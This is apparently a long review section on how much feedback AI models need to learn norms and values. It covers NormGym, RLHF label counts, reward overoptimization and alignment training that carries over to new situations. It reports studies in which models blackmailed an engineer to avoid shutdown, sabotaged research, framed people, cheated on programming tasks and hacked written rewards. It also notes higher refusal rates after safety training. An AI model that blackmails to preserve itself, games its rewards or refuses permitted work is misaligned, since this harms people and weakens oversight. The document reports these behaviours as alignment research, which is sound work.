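| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Best reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
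| Best human run on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

(The last column gives half credit for completing one part of the errand.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's two rows show that telling it the norm raised its score in the café by 46.7 points, to within 9.3 points of a perfect score, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Most of what the two strongest models did learn carried over to the new layout.

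Which type of norm was harder to learn depended on the model. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes with queueing norms and 30% with allocation norms, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% and 48%. A formula based on the number of candidate norms would say that both models need the same amount of feedback.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying the scripted agents. For eight norms on which it had been perfect, they gave every scripted agent an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed perfect on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. One of the other two norms forbade leaving by the bottom door. In that case, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

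### A million steps of practice

For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained a separate neural network from scratch for each norm, with a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% in new layouts.

The networks were able to do the errands. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the two designs completed 100% and 98% of the errands in the café. With the penalties restored, they spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. They had apparently learned that moving was risky, but not which moves the community forbade. Standing still is consistent with every sanction they received, and it would score very well if only violations were counted. It doesn't count as joint success, which also requires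 the newcomer to finish its errand.

### Evidence that the models did not use

Li and colleagues tracked the language models' beliefs by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare them with the true norm at every step, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked a sample of its ratings, agreeing with 70% and disagreeing with 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then hardly at all. These models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties during the other 150 steps, so they were still getting evidence about it.

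The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else penalised, and barely at all after they saw others behave acceptably. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied either on watching others or equally on that and their own experience.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from a different colour group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief until step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

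The first of those 173 moves was enough to refute the belief, because NormGym penalises every violation immediately. A learner of the kind the finite-class bound describes would have dropped the belief after that move, without needing the other 172 observations. Even in a community that punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million.

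The sample-size formulas do not account for this gap, because they assume a learner that uses all its data. If a language model uses only some of its examples, the number it received is only an upper limit on the number it learned from. The care home's managers could record every correction for a year and still not know how many the robot had learned from.

The model may rely on first-hand penalties partly because of how NormGym presents information. The prompt mentions the model's own penalties in words, and its memory keeps the last ten steps plus up to five of its older penalties. Other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the current picture, and the memory does not record them unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning, so a model that misses a cross cannot notice it later. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for the 173 moves, since about three of them happened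 at every step. But the model still had to notice that crosses were missing from the picture. A version of the test that listed everyone's penalties in words would show how much of the problem comes from difficulty reading the picture.

The models' final beliefs also contained much that was not in the norm. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's beliefs, 43% were inventions that the norm neither stated nor implied, and 29% repeated things the prompt had already told it. For a queue that bends to the left, Opus 5 correctly described how to join and move up, but it also invented restrictions on the exit route and on certain areas of the floor. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer and the three-year-olds also tended to invent rules. An imaginary restriction lowers joint success only if it blocks the newcomer's route, but it might matter more in a real home. A robot that wrongly believed it had to stay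 out of the corridor could pass many tests and later fail to help somebody there.

### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill itself to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate training run for each family. In three versions of the training, the model practised either choosing the true norm from a list, choosing permitted moves, or judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth version combined the last two tasks. Each run used 12,800 prompts, with four graded answers to each.

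| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Choose the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Moves and judgements together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model that learned to judge others' moves was right about four times in five on norms it had never practised, but it failed every full episode. To succeed in the café, it had to form a belief from scattered evidence, keep that belief up to date, and plan a route based on it. A developer who tested only the judging task would have reported an impressive result.

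The best result, 13.7%, is also less solid than it looks, because it represents seven successes in 51 episodes (three for each of 17 norms). Better errand-running does not explain these successes, because the model trained only on choosing moves completed nearly as many errands but had only one joint success. Even the best version hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents, so the training did not fix the weakness the larger models had shown.

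The list task separates two possible reasons for failure. In the café, a model has to generate the right norm from an enormous hypothesis class, everything it could express in English. In the list task, it only has to eliminate the wrong norms from a short list. The small model still chose wrongly more than half the time after training, so narrowing down the possibilities was not enough, at least for this model.

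### How the models compare with people

The human score of 88.0% doesn't show that people learn norms much better than Opus 5, which scored 55.3%, because Li and colleagues reported only the best human run on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, which gives 100 runs over 25 norms, or about four per norm. The score of 88% corresponds to 22 of the 25 norms. If every norm had exactly four runs and each run simply passed or failed, the average human success rate could have been anywhere from 22%, if one person succeeded on each of those 22 norms, to 88%, if everyone did. Opus 5's score is in the middle of that range.

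Li and colleagues say they wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, not to measure average human ability. Reporting the best run suits that purpose, and it shows that 200 steps contain enough evidence to learn at least 22 of the norms. To compare people with models, the researchers would have to report every human run, or give each model four attempts and keep the best.

They also list ways in which NormGym is simpler than real life. The norm never changes, every violation brings an immediate and public penalty, and the other agents follow scripts. In the care home, a resident might frown an hour after a violation, or at the wrong person, or only on bad days. Those differences would make learning harder, but many of the home's norms would be familiar, which would make it easier. Li and colleagues trained only one small model, so its seven successes don't show what the same practice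 would do for a model that already learns half of the norms.

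## Experiments: how many labels trained models have needed

In each NormGym training run, the small model received grades on 51,200 practice answers, and the best version succeeded in only seven of 51 episodes with new norms. People usually quote much lower counts for learning from feedback. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and a chatbot trained on 1,000 examples gave answers that people sometimes preferred to GPT-4's. These counts come from very different tasks and do not all measure the same thing.

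### Four well-known counts

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots without showing them the task's score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true score in all eight robot tasks. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results, and in one game the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers also trained a robot to do a backflip, which had no existing score, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

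The networks in these experiments started without pretraining, so the labels had to supply all the information about the goal, but little was needed. Each question had four possible responses (either clip, a tie, or "can't tell"), so 900 responses fit into 225 bytes. The true scores in the robot tasks were simple formulas involving distances, positions and speeds, and the robots learned how to move through practice that needed no labels. The 225 bytes leave out the information in the contractors' instructions. A four-legged robot learned better from people than from automatic labels, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer robots that stood upright.

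The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. This is the coverage problem again, since the early clips did not show the behaviour that training later produced.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used a similar method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's.

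The count is 33,000 labels if each ranking is one label, but between 198,000 and 1.19 million if each comparison is, because labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The comparisons within a ranking are not independent, however. Nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. This caused a problem when OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's pairs together.

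The 85% figure measures how much labellers liked the answers, and mostly reflects how well the model followed instructions. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much when given no such instruction, and far more when told to be toxic. This roughly matches the priorities of the labellers, who had put helpfulness to the user first during training.

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, LIMA, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each contained far more information than a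 comparison does.

Only 13 of those examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the true rate of safe responses to malicious requests could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to give it.

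In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to write norms for 104,000 one-line situations drawn from Reddit, an advice column and a set of short stories. The workers wrote 292,000 of these "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers then trained language models to write rules for new situations. People checked whether the rules had the requested attributes, such as legal status or degree of social pressure, and the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on the attribute.

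The figure of 292,000 measures the size of a catalogue of North American norms, not how many examples a model needs. Workers were told to explain the basics as they would to a five-year-old, and a pretrained language model has probably already read many of those basics.

### The argument over LIMA

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. Two other findings supported this hypothesis. Adding 30 sample dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. When they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data from one source, its answers did not improve.

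That second finding relies on ChatGPT's ratings of the answers' helpfulness on a six-point scale. *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling* (2024) also found a rapid early gain followed by a plateau. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used benchmarks with objectively correct answers and found a different curve. A handful of examples set a model's style, but its performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving as a power law in the number of examples. The plateau may therefore reflect the measure as much as the model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that the small-sample results show only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree.

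Part of the disagreement arose because nobody had defined "superficial". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights. In one case, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72% on school mathematics problems. None of the pretrained models they tested had exceeded 30% without help. Reaching 78% took a program of about 150 kilobytes. The hypothesis therefore looks right for good performance, but much less so for the best possible performance.

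Pretraining can greatly lower the finite-class bound. For a program of 4,358 bits, in the case where no rule is perfect and both tolerances are 0.05, the bound is about 2.4 million examples. For a 0.6-billion-parameter network that stores each weight as a 64-bit number, the same formula gives about 21 trillion (the opening section's figure of 30 trillion came from a slightly looser version). The short program's figure is about nine million times smaller, though still far too high to plan with.

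A learner may need many labels to find even a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the data and computing they used to search for it. In NormGym, 200 steps of feedback often failed to teach GPT-5.6 Sol a norm as short as "Leave only by the left door", which takes 27 characters. The tasks in the 2026 paper were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and the paper uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

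### A few hundred labels near the boundary

Google has reported one of the largest reductions in labels for a task that does involve norms, deciding whether an advertisement breaks a policy. The method in Krause and Chang (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, starts with a language model that is given a description of the policy, such as what counts as clickbait.

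1. The model labels a very large set of ads as violations or benign.
2. A program groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where a group of "violations" overlaps a group of "benign" ads.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that represent more of the data.
4. Some of the experts' labels train the model and the rest test it. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

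The selected pairs resemble the two examples a good teacher would give to show the television volume limit, 37 and 38, which fall on either side of it.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, for two policies and two model sizes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

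| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier policy | Harder policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Same model, expert labels on boundary cases | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Same model, expert labels on boundary cases | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers themselves | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |

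The larger model improved by 55–65% with 250 to 450 training labels, while the smaller one hardly changed. If the model and the experts each marked 40% of cases as violations, a rise in the agreement score from 0.36 to 0.56 would mean that they agreed on 79% of cases instead of 69%, while two experts would agree on 91%. Even after improving, the larger model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did.

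The saving is real but smaller than the title suggests, since a fall from 100,000 training examples to between 250 and 450 is a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The title's factor of 10,000 refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang report only that quality held steady or improved. Testing took another 150 to 250 examples, and two experts rated each example, so the experts made about 800 judgements for the harder policy and 1,300 for the easier one.

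It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing boundary cases. The new labels came from experts instead of crowd workers, and about 40% of the new examples were violations, compared with 5% before. A comparison with 450 randomly chosen, expert-labelled ads would have separated these effects. Krause and Chang stress label quality and say that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when experts agree at a kappa above 0.8.

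*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) similarly saves human labels by having an AI model label preference data first and asking people about selected cases only. This matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. The result makes sense if the AI model already predicts most human preferences correctly, because people then only have to correct its mistakes.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's last layer and ask about comparisons that would reduce it. Their method finished with 44% less error than an older one, but the task was to find the lowest point of a function with two inputs. *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning*, a short 2026 paper, uses a small model to keep choosing new training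 examples for a larger one. This mainly saves computing, which people sometimes also report as data efficiency.

### When optimisation outruns the labels

These are all counts of the labels needed to get a good score. A reward model also has to stay accurate while another system searches for answers that the reward model rates highly. Testing this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced them with the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

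The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model likes best. The distance from the model's ordinary behaviour is then d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n), and the gold score follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α sets how quickly the score rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. The table uses invented values, with α at 1 and two values of β, to show the shape.

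| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the weaker reward model, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold score well when they tested it at n = 60,000.

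More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced the later decline, though no simple formula related α and β to the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, even though the judge never contradicted itself. By contrast, 700 comparisons from people had been enough for simulated robots. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times gave no improvement.

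The fall in the gold score means that the small reward model's errors are not just random noise, and they may, for example, be larger on unusual answers. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus ordinary bell-shaped noise, choosing higher scores would bring smaller gains than expected, but the gold score would still rise. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, which the theory of pessimism seems to support, worked no better here than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

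*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for data, the square-root-of-logarithm rule from the opening section. It explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments. Under this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify optimising only about 2.3 units of divergence (the square of d) further.

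Their theory treats each possible answer as a separate draw from a bell curve, so judging one answer gives no information about the quality of another. More comparisons help only by letting the system choose the best answer from a larger set, which improves the result very slowly as the set grows. Learning a norm ought to work differently, because a single correction about the corridor should apply to every corridor. The theory's close fit means the experimental results can be explained without assuming that reward models learn general rules, though it does not prove that they fail to learn them.

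### Correcting a reward that somebody wrote

Developers can often write down most of what they want, but the written version may still go wrong when a model is trained to optimise it. In one traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway's entrance ramp, which kept other cars from joining and slowing the traffic.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction, which is added to it. In each round, the researchers train a system on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference system, which can be mediocre. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training keeps the correction close to zero. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the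 worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, because written rewards usually fail by overrating something.

The experiments covered the traffic problem, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and a small game about watering tomatoes. In all four, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning the whole reward from comparisons, and it usually needed far fewer comparisons to do well. After two rounds of correction, it did clearly better than the alternatives in everything except traffic, where one alternative did as well. The written reward reduces the number of comparisons needed, as a short list of candidate rules would, because the comparisons only have to identify where it is wrong.

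Each result is an average of only three runs, and the researchers generated all the comparisons from the simulators' true rewards. When they optimised against the corrected rewards for longer, performance eventually got worse in the insulin task but not in the traffic or pandemic tasks. The corrected insulin reward therefore still had errors that longer optimisation could exploit.

### The four questions applied

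The table applies the opening section's four questions to each result.

| Result and labels | Did the learner already know the rule? | Unfamiliar situations? | Survives optimisation? | Real labellers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: 700–5,500 comparisons per task | No | No, the same task | Mostly, with new labels throughout | Yes, judging goals set in advance |
| InstructGPT: 33,000 rankings, plus demonstrations | Largely | A few, such as other languages | Partly tested, with a penalty to limit it | Yes, agreeing 73% of the time |
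| Zhou and colleagues: 1,000 examples | Largely | 20 prompts of unfamiliar types | No reward model | Yes, but chosen for a uniform style |
| Forbes and colleagues: 292,000 rules | Probably | New situations, similar sources | No reward model | Yes, from one region |
| Krause and Chang: 250–450 expert labels | Had a description of it | No, the same policies | Not tested | Yes, experts who mostly agreed |
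| Vergara-Browne and colleagues: bits, not labels | Largely | Standard benchmarks | No reward model | No |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: up to 90,000 comparisons | Partly | Only those that optimisation produced | No, quality fell | No |
| Aouad and colleagues: up to 300,000 comparisons | Partly | Only those that optimisation produced | Within a limit that depends on the data | No |
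| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: simulated comparisons | Had a flawed version of it | No, the same four tasks | In two tasks, but not for insulin | No |

No row of the table combines an unknown norm, an unfamiliar situation and real labellers. One reason is that researchers need to know the right answer to score a model, so they choose norms that people largely agree on and have often written about. A pretrained model is most likely to have learned these norms already. The test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases because someone has already collected and labelled them. Both choices reduce the number of labels needed, but readers can't see this effect in the final count.

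Christiano and colleagues avoided the first problem by starting without pretraining, but their robots learned a physical skill. NormGym avoided it by inventing norms, and most models then struggled. Somebody could combine the two approaches by running Google's method on an invented advertising policy, such as a ban on naming a price before the product, without describing the policy to the model. If a real policy needed 450 labels and an equally simple invented one needed 20,000, the difference would be a rough estimate of how many labels pretraining and the written description had saved. It would take a separate test to find out whether the model also applied the policy to radio scripts or shop windows.

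## Experiments: whether a trained value carries over to new situations

To find out whether a model has learned a value, researchers can train it on one kind of situation and test it on another. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, with mixed results. In one experiment, training on 3 million tokens of conversation nearly eliminated a form of misbehaviour that the conversations were not about. In another, researchers trained one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems behaving well, and a second model on the same amount about AI systems behaving badly. Outside the documents' subject, the two models behaved in much the same way.

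### Near-copies of the test

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In the best known, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of what it did next, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

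Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments at greater length in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mostly used a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged how often it misbehaved over three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without extra training, the average was 22%.

The researchers began by training on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI system a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude turned down the unethical option, but training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. One likely reason is that Claude had written the answers itself and already behaved well about four times in five, so most transcripts showed it doing what it would have done anyway.

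The researchers then improved the answers by adding an instruction, while generating transcripts, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training. Claude still turned down the unethical option, but now it explained why. In one transcript, it agrees that the company is judging it by an unfair measure, notes that altering the performance data would be falsification, and decides to object openly.

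| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons probably helped because a refusal without reasons fits many rules, including "refuse when you might get caught". An objection to falsifying records is evidence against that rule and applies to records in any setting.

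But training on near-copies improved little besides the test score. It did not improve the results of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, apparently even when the answers included reasons. When training resembles a test this closely, the test measures roughly what a PAC guarantee covers, which is performance on the same mix of cases. "Turn down the unethical option in stories like this" and "be honest even when it costs you your goal" both fit every near-copy, so adding more near-copies cannot distinguish between them. Similarly, the care robot could not learn from more ordinary evenings whether to wait for the end of the news or for seven o'clock. An audit can include situations where the two rules require different actions.

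Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no near-copies in its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

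Training aimed at benchmarks can carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would improve several public benchmarks at once, for ten failures including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in audits using multi-turn conversations. This may be because fewer narrow rules fit all the benchmarks when they come from different researchers.

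### Advice for somebody else's dilemma

In the data that worked best, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests immediate automatic action only when it is easy to reverse.

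About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. Those 3 million tokens are perhaps 2,700 conversations, if the one about the power grid is of typical length. The model trained on advice also did best in the audit. The narrow rule about stories with an unethical option could not have produced any of this advice, so the training did not reinforce that rule.

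The 28-fold reduction in data is approximate. Both rates are close to zero, where the test has little room to show a difference, and near-copies with reasons had already reached 3% with 29 million tokens. The researchers also compared many versions of their data on the same test, so the best score is partly a result of selection. The audit is more convincing because it covers more than the three dilemmas.

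The value of the advice also depended heavily on a rewriting step. After drafting an answer, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and revised the answer to match. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. The number of examples would not distinguish the dataset with rewritten answers from the one without them.

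### One set of cheeses, two values

Some developers write a "Model Spec" or constitution, then fine-tune a model on conversations that follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage before fine-tuning that trains the model on documents discussing the spec. They tested its effect by teaching models to prefer some cheeses to others.

The training conversations expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Somebody with these preferences might value affordability, value American things, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

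The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on cheese showed the values less strongly.

In Bayesian terms, each cheese conversation is equally likely under either value, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the documents make affordability twenty times as likely as attachment to America, the odds stay at twenty to one however many conversations follow. The conversations probably helped by providing evidence against the possibility that the model's preferences are unrelated to what it read.

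The finite-class bound can take such expectations into account. Suppose the designers give every rule a weight P, with the weights adding up to 1, and the learner picks the heaviest rule that fits all its examples. Almost the same proof as before then gives

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))

where P is the weight of the true rule. With both tolerances at 0.05, a rule with a weight of one in fifty needs about 138 examples, the figure for fifty equally likely norms. With a weight of one half it needs about 74, and with a weight of one in a million about 336. The rule and the source of examples are the same in all three cases. The number of examples needed is therefore a property of the data and the learner's prior together, and a count from one model may not apply to another that starts with different expectations. Even then, the guarantee for the cheese-trained models would cover only more questions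 about cheese.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In tests where an email agent discovers that the company may replace it, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it only to 48% and 14%.

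With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less conversation data to reach the same level of behaviour. That figure excludes the 41 million tokens of documents and comes from one training run per setting. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The spec also discusses the temptations that appear in the test, so the test differed from the training more in form than in subject.

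Li and colleagues started with a spec of five bare rules and added either the reasons for the rules or detailed sub-rules of similar length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explaining the reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

### Rewards for good behaviour in one field

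In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour. They had a language model generate difficult conversations by combining one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of twelve fields, such as law or health. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared the result with a baseline model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

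The model with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 benchmarks, and the decline was significant on three.

In a second version, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Health conversations therefore changed how the model wrote code, although cheating remained common. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, leaving out health and science, and found gains on health tests.

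The reward criteria mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative benchmarks, while the original rewards had improved seven of them. The number of conversations alone would not have predicted this difference.

Part of the gain may come from caution. The model at least partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, since the model still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 benchmarks, counting only questions that neither model refused.

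The improvement was also smaller on real conversations. Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks drew on data from people using OpenAI's products, and the average gain on those was 3.6 points. If both averages weight each benchmark equally, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The real conversations may test different things, but 3.6 points is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

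Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test can look very different from the training data and still depend on the same trait. For example, admitting that a medical citation cannot be verified and refusing to fake a programming result both require honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that much of what people mean by good behaviour depends on a few general tendencies. If that is right, a learner needs far fewer examples than the number of situations suggests. Their evidence for the hypothesis is moderate. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, though a single common factor explained 28% of the variation.

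### Documents that later training outweighed

A different OpenAI experiment gave a much less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems choose to behave well. A second trained on as many documents in which they behave badly, and the third trained on neither set. All three were then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

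On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. A wider set of chat tests showed no consistent difference between the version trained on documents about good AI systems and the version trained on documents about bad ones. The version with the good examples blackmailed less often, but the version with the bad examples scored higher on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the systems worked as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the documents' subject, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did.

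Each set of documents came to about 340 million tokens, eight times as many as Li and colleagues used. The difference in results may have more to do with the training that followed. Li and colleagues' documents explained the training conversations that came next, and neither worked nearly as well alone. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the later training contained no examples of the values for the documents to explain.

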